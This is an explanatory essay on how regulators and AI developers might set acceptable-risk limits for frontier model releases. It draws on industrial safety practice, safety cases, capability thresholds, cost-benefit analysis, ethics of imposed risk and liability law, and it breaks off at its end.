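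A risk limit means little unless it specifies which harms it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, as Koessler and colleagues describe, so the total hardly changed. Similarly, a limit for biological attacks alone should be lower than a limit for all the harm a model could do.

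It is also hard to choose the area and period that a risk limit for AI should cover. The US nuclear regulator's societal limit considers people within 50 miles of the plant, but an AI model's victims could live anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but they point out that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit could miss the harm.

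How much risk is acceptable also depends on the benefits. People tolerate a chemical plant partly for what it produces, and Koessler and colleagues think the benefits of AI may not be comparable with those of any other industry. That could justify a looser limit, but the argument would need evidence. Campos and colleagues would make the developer responsible for documenting and justifying any large departure from the norms of other industries.

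These objections weaken the British result much more than the Dutch one, because changing what counts as one activity could plausibly explain a factor of a thousand but hardly a factor of a billion.

### ALARP

When a risk is below the upper limit but in the tolerable region, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British law has imposed a duty of this kind on employers since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. In practice, the operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

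The example release is too risky for the tolerable region under either of the limits above. Suppose, though, that a regulator had set a looser limit, so that a 1-in-10,000 chance of the attack was tolerable. The developer could buy a safeguard for $300 million that, like the restricted release, prevents $117 million of expected harm. It fails a plain cost-benefit test, because it costs about 2.6 times what it is worth. Whether ALARP requires it depends on the meaning of "grossly":

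| A cost is too high if it exceeds the harm prevented by | Most the developer must spend | Is the $300 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| any amount (plain cost-benefit test) | $117 million | No |
| more than 3 times | $351 million | Yes |
| more than 10 times | $1.17 billion | Yes |

HSE's guidance sets this factor at 1 or more throughout the tolerable region, rising as the risk approaches the upper limit. It mentions 10 as a suggested maximum but does not specify how the factor should rise across the region. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for holding back innovation.

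ALARP also depends on the money value that cost-benefit analysis assigns to a life. The calculation above uses the American figure of $13 million per life. The British guidance used about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, preventing the nine expected deaths is worth about £15 million, and even with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend at most £150 million. That is well below the safeguard's $300 million cost at recent exchange rates, so ALARP would not require the safeguard.

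For rare catastrophes, ALARP adds very little once the operator has met a strict limit. At the extended British limit of 1 in 10 million, the expected harm from the example release would be only $130,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have to spend at most $1.3 million a year under ALARP, even if that spending removed the risk entirely.

HSE expects an operator to follow established good practice before doing any of this arithmetic, whatever its risk estimate shows. HSE says good practice controls the risk well enough in most cases, but new or poorly studied hazards may have none to follow, and the regulator then has to examine other options from the start. Many of the dangers of frontier AI fall into this second group. Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about how to manage them.

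### The order of preference among safeguards

Engineers prefer some safeguards to others even when the estimated reduction in risk is the same. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the product-safety standard, tells designers to work through them in this order:

1. Design the hazard out of the product, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one.
2. Add guards and protective devices, such as a cover over a blade or an automatic shut-off valve.
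3. Give users information, such as warnings and instructions, about the risk that is left.

HSE works from similar principles, which call for removing the risk if possible, otherwise tackling it at its source, and choosing measures that protect everyone over those that protect one person at a time. This order puts the most reliable measures first, because a chemical that is not on the site cannot leak, while a valve can jam and a warning works only if people read it and act on it every time.

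For an AI model, designing out the hazard could mean leaving detailed work on dangerous viruses out of the training data so the model never learns it. Guards include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring, and checks on who is using the model. The usage policy is information for users, and it does nothing against an attacker who intends the harm it forbids. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities is a guard, because the abilities are still in the model and somebody might get past the restriction.

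Removing a hazard, the first choice in the order, is harder for AI than for a factory. Koessler and colleagues note that an ability which helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Removing that ability from the model would remove both uses. Developers therefore rely heavily on guards, and they can trust a guard only as far as the evidence shows that it works.

### How to build a safety case

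A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In industries such as energy and petrochemicals, companies once showed that a plant was safe mainly by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules did not cover. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the outcome is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

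Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each of them for an imaginary AI model:

- The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million a year.
- The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use online, while another AI system looks for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. After that the developer must write a new one.
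- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, even if it tried.
- The evidence includes experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous, tests for those abilities, attempts by outsiders to draw them out, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release.

The limit in this sketch is only an illustration. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, it is a hundred times stricter than the extended British limit and a hundred times looser than the Dutch one.

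The developer of the example release could not use the same argument, because its model can help with an attack. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more dangerous systems base their argument on their safeguards instead, or on evidence that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to break its main claim into smaller ones: that attackers rarely get past the filters, that staff notice those who do, and that the company can cut them off before they learn enough. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the main claim fails if any necessary one is false.

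Someone who did not write the safety case should then look for its weakest claim. Usually, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks the case before it goes to the decision-makers, such as the board of directors or a regulator. Critics say that safety cases can create a false sense of security because a good one is hard to write and to check.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

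Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies translate a risk threshold into capability thresholds, because a developer can measure whether a model solves a set of biology problems but not a 1-in-10-million chance of an attack. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer first sets the limit on risk, then builds a risk model that maps the paths from the AI model's abilities to the harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

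The example release can show how this works. Suppose its 1-in-10,000 risk comes from a single path with four steps:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A capable group attempts an attack during the year | 1 in 10 |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 1 in 10 |
| The model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one | 1 in 20 |
| The successful attack kills 100,000 people | 1 in 5 |

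The developer has little influence over the first and last steps. It can change how much the model helps and how often the safeguards fail. To meet the extended British limit of 1 in 10 million, it could combine them in these ways:

| Chance that the model's help makes the difference | Highest permitted failure rate of the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | No safeguards needed |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
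| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row gives the capability threshold. A model that helps attackers more than this needs safeguards, and the required quality of the safeguards rises with the model's capability. Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship in general terms, using a "key risk indicator" to measure danger and a "key control indicator" to measure protection. Once the developer has fixed the acceptable risk and one indicator, the other follows. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few ways to reduce the most serious risks, so in practice the thing they can adjust is often the model's capability.

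The hard part is connecting a test score to a real attack. Campos and colleagues propose a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing one another's answers. The experts might decide, for example, which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the result is tied to a specific increase in risk, although that link still rests on the experts' judgement.

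Proving that safeguards work is no easier. To be 95% confident that they fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need to make about 30,000 independent attempts without getting past them once. Even then, there would be little evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker using a method the testers hadn't tried.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and did not estimate how likely the harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have other defences. Ziosi and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is difficult to say which safeguards are enough when a capability threshold is not linked to a particular way of causing harm. They also doubted that such thresholds suit risks that do not show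 up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Some use their own previous model as the baseline, and others use a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow unnoticed. Each new model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as these increases add up.

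The two proposals differ on what should happen when a model fails. Campos and colleagues would require the developer to pause development until it can achieve the required protection. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable for such a strict rule. They would let a crossed risk threshold trigger a warning to the board or the regulator, or another round of tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if the capability brings substantial benefits. The first proposal would stop the example release, while the second would let the board approve it even after learning that the risk was a thousand times too high.

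## Is an acceptable-risk limit only a cost-benefit judgement made earlier?

An acceptable-risk limit works differently from a cost-benefit analysis, because a developer cannot use the benefits of its own model to excuse a risk above the limit. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can object that whoever chose the limit that stops the example release must have had benefits in mind, and this is largely right about how people should choose limits.

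### The argument and its weak step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any limit above zero accepts some chance of harm.
2. The only good reason to accept a chance of harm is a benefit.
3. To judge that a benefit is worth a chance of harm is to do a cost-benefit analysis.
4. So anyone who sets a limit above zero has done a cost-benefit analysis, whether or not they show the figures.

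Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 2 is hard to deny. Regulators ignore some risks simply because they are tiny, but ignoring them saves time and money, which is also a benefit.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because people can weigh benefits against harms without adding up everyone's gains and losses. They can ask, for example, whether those at risk share in the benefit. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are based mostly on general welfare but can also reflect fairness or rights. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A cost-benefit analysis that values every life equally would give a chance of death in a prison the same weight as an equal chance in an office.

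The British limit is also hard to explain as a cost-benefit judgement about a whole activity. In its extended form, it allows an expected loss of only $130,000 a year from an accident of any given size. A regulator who set the limit at the break-even point would be valuing the activity at only $130,000 a year, far too little for a large chemical works.

The limit makes more sense as a judgement about safeguards. If most plants can afford to keep their risk below it, society loses little by enforcing it. Society could lose a lot by applying the same limit to AI if developers can't afford to meet it.

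### Starr's study of the risks people accept

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of setting limits: inferring them from risks people already accept, copying other industries, and cost-benefit analysis. The first uses the revealed-preference method, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr applied this method to technological risk in 1969.

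Starr compared the risk of death from various activities with their benefits in dollars. He assumed that accident records show consistent patterns, and that these patterns last long enough to guide future decisions. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his main findings:

- People accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as the involuntary risks they accept.
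- The risk people accept rises roughly with the third power of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Such findings could lead directly to a limit. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. He took this as the number of deaths society had agreed to accept in return for electricity, and judged nuclear plants against it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he also proposed an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on each person's risk from nuclear power, which he considered equal to the normal risks of everyday life. British regulators later used the same figure as their upper limit for the public. Starr thought technologists should only estimate the risks and leave society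 to decide which to accept.

If Starr was right, society had been weighing benefits against deaths all along, and a limit based on its behaviour would record the result. But when Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data, they got very different results:

| Data | Power of the benefit, Starr | Power of the benefit, reanalysis | Accepted risk if the benefit doubles, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages and accidents | 3 | about 1 | about 2 times |
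| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | about 64 times |

The result for miners changed because Starr had treated their whole wage as payment for danger, while Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, roughly what miners earned for the work itself. Starr's curve for involuntary risks was based on only four points. One of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. He valued another, electricity, at about $1,000 a person, but a different method gave about $100.

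The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so the gap between them depends on the size of the benefit. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but they considered any fixed ratio, such as Starr's 1,000, speculative. They did not trust their own curves either, because they had too few data points.

In 1978, a group of psychologists tested Starr's approach by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the existing risks were too high, and their ratings showed little relation between existing risk and benefit. But they considered higher risks acceptable for activities with larger benefits.

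This small, unrepresentative survey supports part of the argument, since people do seem to think that benefits should affect how much risk is acceptable. It undermines another part because people don't necessarily accept the risks they live with, so a regulator cannot find the right limit just by measuring those risks. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, likewise call society's system for managing risk "deeply flawed". They argue that people overreact to some risks and neglect others, such as those from cars and diet.

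The same problem would arise if someone inferred an acceptable level of AI risk from the number of people who use AI models. Most users know little about the chance of a catastrophe, and people who don't use the models haven't chosen to accept the risk.

### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many use the same limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year. A regulator that copies a limit also adopts whatever judgement about benefits lay behind it, even if the new activity is much more useful, or much less useful, than the original one.

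Copying a risk limit from another activity works best when both activities produce the same thing. In 1983 the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Because both produce electricity, the regulator could compare their dangers without putting a value on electricity. An AI model that only replaced an older product could be compared in the same way, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and no older product offers them all.

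### The maritime ratio

Few regulators appear to have set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. The main exception Koessler and colleagues found is maritime regulators, who use a ratio to set how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue. In a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, the ship-certification company DNV GL (2015) reviewed the risk criteria of different industries and updated the limits for ships.

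As an invented example, suppose airlines earn $100 billion a year and 50 people die in crashes each year. That is $2 billion of revenue per death, so a ferry that earns $200 million a year would be allowed to cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one every ten years.

The regulator can turn this allowance into a limit for accidents of every size. If the ferry carries up to 1,000 people and the FN-curve has a slope of −1, the expected number of deaths is:

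> Expected deaths = F₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7.5 × F₁

Here F₁ is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. If expected deaths are set at 0.1 a year, the limit is about 1 in 75 a year for these accidents and about 1 in 75,000 a year for an accident that kills all 1,000 people.

This limit is a cost-benefit judgement made earlier, but it depends on copying another industry's balance between deaths and benefits. The method assumes that aviation has struck the right balance and applies it to ships.

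Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI models are worth. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may not include benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. With the invented ratio, a model that causes ten expected deaths a year, like the example release, would need revenue of $20 billion. A developer that earned $15 billion could pass by raising its prices by a third, if no customers left, without making the model safer or more useful. A free model would have no revenue, so it could never pass, no matter how many lives it saved.

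Koessler and colleagues nevertheless think cost-benefit analysis may be the right way to set limits for AI, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match. Whoever does the analysis must decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. They must also decide whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

### Setting a limit and applying it

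Even a limit set by cost-benefit analysis works differently from that analysis once it is in force. The British regulator disregards benefits when a risk is above its upper limit, and Koessler and colleagues interpret this kind of guidance as being about applying a limit rather than setting one. Benefits should always count when someone sets the limit, and they can justify a looser one. But a developer cannot then justify exceeding the limit by arguing that its own model is especially useful.

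This can do great harm if the model really is exceptional. Suppose a model carries the same risk as the example release, ten expected deaths a year, but would speed up the development of a vaccine and save 20,000 lives in its first year. The extended British limit would still forbid the release, because the risk is 1,000 times the maximum it allows.

One reply is that the developer could let only a few vaccine laboratories use the model, under supervision, which might keep most of the benefit. These restrictions would have to make the attack 1,000 times less likely, which may be possible if the main danger is that a stranger gets access.

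Regulators could also set a looser limit in advance for models with large medical benefits. That would solve the problem if they could define the category well, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary models as medical. If no restriction or exception works, a strict limit leads to nearly 20,000 more deaths in this case, and its supporters have to argue that it prevents more harm in other cases.

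### Why it helps to fix the limit in advance

The best argument for setting a limit in advance is that people who want to release a model are bad judges of its risk. By the time a model is ready, the developer has spent heavily on it and may have promised it to customers. Koessler and colleagues note that companies then have strong incentives to decide that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. A limit set before anyone has estimated the model's risk makes it harder for them to do so.

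But the developer can still lower the estimate. The risk of the example release is the product of the chances of four separate steps. If the developer sets each chance at a sixth of its true value, the estimate falls by a factor of nearly 1,300, and the release passes the extended British limit.

To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much the model helps them release it. Steering the result towards approval is harder if nobody estimates the whole chain.

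A commitment made in advance can also become outdated. Suppose an epidemic begins a year after the regulator sets the limit. The vaccine model is then far more valuable than anyone expected, and keeping the old limit could lead to thousands of deaths. The regulator could change the limit for all models of that kind, preferably before it sees the risk estimate for any particular one. This takes time during an emergency, but it means the company that wants to sell the model doesn't make the decision.

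Whether a fixed limit saves lives overall depends on how often developers would make mistakes without it. Suppose optimistic estimates sometimes lead developers to release a model with a 1-in-20 chance of causing the same attack, or 5,000 expected deaths. Four such mistakes would cancel out the lives saved by one vaccine model. If there would be more than four for each vaccine model the limit blocks, cost-benefit analysis favours keeping the limit over judging each release separately.

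### Protection for each person

A limit on individual risk also protects people who would bear a large share of the danger. The risk from the example release is 1 in 800 million for each person if it is spread evenly over the whole world. If it fell entirely on 10,000 people, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the British upper limit for the public. A cost-benefit analysis would count the same $130 million loss in both cases.

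Starr also recognised that the distribution of harm can matter. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of one person being disabled for a year, or 365 people for a day each. The total time is the same, but on one way of valuing harm, the year-long disability is worse because each further day is worse for the same person than the last. An analyst could account for this in a cost-benefit analysis by giving extra weight to concentrated harm. But a large enough total benefit could still outweigh that harm, which a limit prevents.

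The vaccine model shows that this kind of protection can fail. If its benefits and risks were spread evenly over the world, the vaccine would reduce each person's risk of death by 1 in 400,000, while the attack would add only 1 in 800 million. Everyone would be safer if the developer released the model, so individual risk gives no reason to block it. The British individual limit would not block it, and only the societal limit does.

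The case is harder when the vaccine saves some people and the attack threatens others. Someone who believes in a right not to be put in danger may say that society should not impose a large risk on a few people to save many others from a disease. A supporter of cost-benefit analysis will answer that the people with the disease have just as much at stake. Better estimates would not settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same figures.

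### The burden of proof

A developer that has to prove its risk is below a limit must look for evidence that it might otherwise prefer not to have. The developer can do most of this work better than anyone else because it has the model, the staff and the test results.

But a developer may fail to prove that a model is safe even when it is. If the vaccine model's risk were really well below the limit, about 1,700 more people would die for each month of further tests. Zeckhauser and Viscusi complain that people often give too much weight to harm caused by acting and too little to harm caused by not acting. A rule that requires proof only from those who want to release a model can make that error worse. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by allowing a small, supervised release during the tests, or by requiring less proof when delay would be very harmful.

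The developer also cannot get some of the evidence itself. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about possible attackers. In the example, the developer can test its safeguards, but it has little basis for estimating a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group will attempt an attack. If the government keeps its intelligence secret, the developer may be unable to prove its case.

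### Cost-benefit analysis below a fixed ceiling

A mixed rule uses both methods. The decision-maker rejects every option whose risk is above a fixed ceiling, then chooses the remaining option with the largest expected net benefit. ALARP is a stricter version, because it requires safeguards that cost somewhat more than they are worth. A version for ships sets the ceiling on a crew member's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year. Below the ceiling, it requires any safety measure that costs less than $3 million for each death it prevents.

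Suppose the developer of the example release could also offer the model only to organisations it has vetted, which would bring $5 billion in benefits and reduce the chance of an attack to 1 in 20 million:

| Option | Chance of the attack | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 in 10,000 | $24.87 billion |
| Release without the most dangerous abilities | 1 in 100,000 | $24.94 billion |
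| Release to vetted organisations only | 1 in 20 million | $5.00 billion |
| Withhold the model | None | $0 |

Without a ceiling, the developer would release the model to the public without its most dangerous abilities. Under the extended British limit, it would release the model only to vetted organisations, and the Dutch limit would rule out every release.

The mixed rule addresses two common complaints. A nearly worthless product with a small risk no longer passes just because it is under the limit, and a very large benefit no longer justifies unlimited risk. The developer must also compare different kinds of release, whereas a simple limit would let it choose any that passed.

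It leaves open where the ceiling should be. In the table, the British ceiling costs nearly $20 billion in benefits to prevent about one expected death, some 1,500 times the value the analysis gives to a life. Anyone who defends the ceiling has to explain what the calculation leaves out, such as the chance that the risk estimate is badly wrong or the wider damage from losing 100,000 people at once. The vaccine model's risk would still exceed the ceiling, so regulators would also have to decide whether to allow exceptions and who could grant them.

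## What if the public bears the harm while developers take the profit?

The developer of the example release would earn $5 billion, while many of the people the release put at risk would never use the model. This creates three problems that people often treat as one. First, a release can benefit the developer even when it leaves society worse off overall. Second, even when society benefits overall, some people may end up worse off and receive no compensation. Third, the people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it. A remedy for one problem may not solve the others. For instance, a tax can make a developer more careful without compensating the people harmed.

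### The developer's break-even point and society's

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The example release has both kinds. An attack would kill people who had no say in the release, and users, who also had no say, would gain $20 billion beyond what they pay.

Suppose that victims' families could collect at most $100 billion from the developer. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so claimants can reach only the company's own assets and insurance. For a sense of scale, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, as reported by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The developer's break-even probability is then:

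> Profit ÷ damages it would actually pay = $5 billion ÷ $100 billion = 5%

Society breaks even when the chance of the attack is about 1.9%. Between 1.9% and 5%, the developer gains from a release that makes society worse off. If the developer had to pay for the whole $1.3 trillion loss, it would break even at about 0.4%, and between 0.4% and 1.9% it would hold back a release that would benefit society.

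| Chance of the attack | Expected net benefit to society | To the developer, if it pays at most $100 billion | To the developer, if it pays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $24.87 billion | $4.99 billion | $4.87 billion |
| 1% | $12 billion | $4 billion | −$8 billion |
| 3% | −$14 billion | $2 billion | −$34 billion |

At the example's own probability of 1 in 10,000, release comes out ahead in all three sums. The developer's incentives still affect its choice of safeguards. The restricted release gives up $50 million in benefits to prevent $117 million of expected harm, but it would lower the developer's own expected damages by only $9 million. If $10 million of the lost benefits would have been the developer's profit, it does better with a full release.

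The developer's break-even point would match society's if claimants could collect $260 billion from the developer, because it would then pay a fifth of the loss and keep a fifth of the benefits. In general, a developer is too willing to release a model when its share of the benefits is larger than the share of the losses it would pay.

### How much of the benefit developers keep

Most innovators probably keep much less than a fifth of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and he assumed, partly from patent data, that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. Over time, innovators keep 2.2% of the total gain, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%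 across his estimates. This figure is an average for the whole economy and counts only profits above a normal return on investment. Drug companies appear to keep much more.

Surveys suggest that users also get most of the gains from AI. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a payment, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The annual figure was $116 billion in July 2025, and a later survey by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *What is generative AI worth?*, put it at $183 billion in July 2026. By comparison, worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Collis calculated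 that consumers received about 93% of the American gains in 2024.

These figures are rough, because people were answering a hypothetical question and the revenue estimate leaves out what businesses pay. The question also covered all AI tools together, so the answers are little help in estimating what one more model is worth to someone who already has a rival's. The figures are better evidence of how users and developers divide the gains than of the benefit from a single release.

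If the example developer kept only 2.2% of the $25 billion, its profit would be $550 million. Full liability would deter it from deploying once the probability of the attack reached about 1 in 2,400, although society would still gain at 1 in 60. If claimants could recover at most $100 billion, the developer's break-even point would be 0.55%, which is still more cautious than society would want. But if the attack would kill a million people, the same developer would accept too much risk. Society's break-even point would fall to 0.19%, while the developer's would stay at 0.55% because it cannot lose more than $100 billion.

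A developer facing full liability could also charge its users for the risk. At a 1% chance of attack, its expected damages are $13 billion, or $8 billion more than its profit. Users gain $20 billion beyond what they pay, so together they could cover the extra $8 billion. But they value the product very differently. Half the users in the March survey would have given up every AI tool for about $11 a month, far below the average, so a large price rise would drive many of them away.

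### Losses without compensation

The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require anyone to compensate the losers. Paying everyone for the risk before an attack would be impractical. If the risk is spread over the whole world, the $130 million expected loss is 1.6 cents per person, less than it would cost to send the money. After an attack, $100 billion would give 100,000 bereaved families $1 million each, about a thirteenth of the value the analysis placed on each life.

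The developer could instead spend the $130 million on something that protects nearly everyone it puts at risk, such as a system for detecting new diseases. That would avoid billions of tiny payments and might also reduce deaths. But the developer would still be the one who decided that this was a fair exchange.

### Risks imposed without consent

Compensating people for a risk is different from getting their consent. A volunteer in a drug trial may accept a risk without payment, while someone who is sent 38 cents in the post for bearing a risk has been compensated without agreeing to it. However, nobody could get the consent of all 8 billion people. If each person had a veto, one refusal would block any release, and the same rule would block most roads and power stations.

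In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to allow some imposed risks without simply adding up benefits. He starts from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. The right needs exceptions, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Hansson would allow a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, since most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars themselves.

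The example release might fail Hansson's test even though its total benefits are large. About 44% of Americans aged 18 to 64 did not use generative AI in late 2025, according to the adoption figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. Many of them may still benefit, for example from medicines developed with AI. But a farmer who gets neither the model nor the medicines bears a risk for other people's advantage. Under Hansson's rule, users' $20 billion gain does not justify that risk, and the developer would have to show that the farmer also benefits from the wider system.

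Contractualist philosophers also object to adding up benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to many people cannot outweigh one person's very serious loss. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks during the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must stop the broadcast to rescue him, however many people are watching.

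Contractualists disagree about how to treat small risks. Some judge a person's objection before anyone knows who will be harmed, and discount it by that person's own chance of harm. Johann Frick defends this "ex ante" view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of a complete cure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks it is permissible because it is the better bet for every child. Supporters of the "ex post" view reply that somebody will almost certainly die, and that this person's objection to dying should count in full, however small their own chance of dying was.

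The two views can give opposite answers for the example release. Suppose 200 million users each gain $100. (Contractualists don't usually put objections in dollars, but it makes the comparison easier.) On the ex ante view, each bystander objects to a risk worth 1.6 cents, far less than the $100 a user would lose without the model, so release is permissible. One ex post version discounts a victim's objection by the 1 in 10,000 chance that *anybody* dies. At $13 million per life, that objection is worth $1,300, more than any user's gain, so release is wrong.

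Each view has an awkward consequence. Ex post contractualism could forbid air travel, because planes sometimes kill people on the ground and most passengers gain only convenience. Ex ante contractualism would allow a practice that is certain to kill people for a modest benefit to others, as long as nobody can tell in advance who will die. Anyone who finds the second consequence worse has a reason to oppose the example release whatever the cost-benefit figures are.

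### Do the risks even out over many decisions?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people should judge the method over many decisions. John Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society keeps choosing the options with the largest total gains, almost everyone is likely to be better off eventually.

Suppose each public project gives $200 to half the population, chosen at random, and costs everyone else $100. After one project, half the people are worse off. After 100 projects with independent draws, the average person has gained $5,000 and fewer than 1 person in 2,000 has lost money overall, even though the winners never had to compensate the losers.

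The argument depends on three features of this example: different people lose each time, the losses are small enough to recover from, and more projects will follow. But people who never use AI and see few of its indirect benefits may lose every time, so more releases would add to their risk without offsetting their losses.

Small risks of death can even out over many releases, even though death is permanent. If developers made 1,000 releases like the example over several decades, each person's total added risk of death would be about 1 in 800,000, and the chance of at least one attack would be nearly 10%. If they shared in the benefits, most people could expect gains that far outweigh that personal risk. Although an attack would be terrible, society would survive it and later releases could benefit the survivors, so Hicks's argument works fairly well for the example release.

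The argument that people who lose from one release will gain from later ones fails for a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins the world economy. Such a disaster would hit everyone at once, and no later gains would make up for it. If each release carried a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of it happening within 100 releases would be about 63%. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can still argue that a particular release is worth the risk, but can no longer promise that later releases will make up for the losses.

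### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law is meant to bring a developer's cost-benefit calculation closer to society's by making the developer pay for the harm it causes. In the United States, a victim usually has to prove negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat operator negligent because the boat had no working radio. Few tugs had one at the time, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Courts can therefore require more care than is usual in an industry.

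The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a victim suing for negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, not releasing the model does not count as one. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution could therefore release the example model and owe victims nothing, even when the chance of attack is 3% and the expected net loss to society is $14 billion.

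Strict liability closes this gap because the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way. The 5% break-even point assumes that strict liability applies and that claimants always win. If they had a one-in-five chance of winning, the developer's expected payment after an attack would fall to $20 billion and its break-even point would rise to 25%.

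Claimants suing a developer might well lose, because a terrorist's decision to attack comes between the model's release and the deaths. The nuclear industry offers a precedent for holding the developer responsible anyway. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate.

### Liability law in late 2026

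No American law yet makes developers pay for all catastrophic harm regardless of fault. California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the act gives victims no right to sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* describes more interest among state legislators in new rights to sue over narrower harms, such as sexual deepfakes.

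Members of Congress have proposed broader liability:

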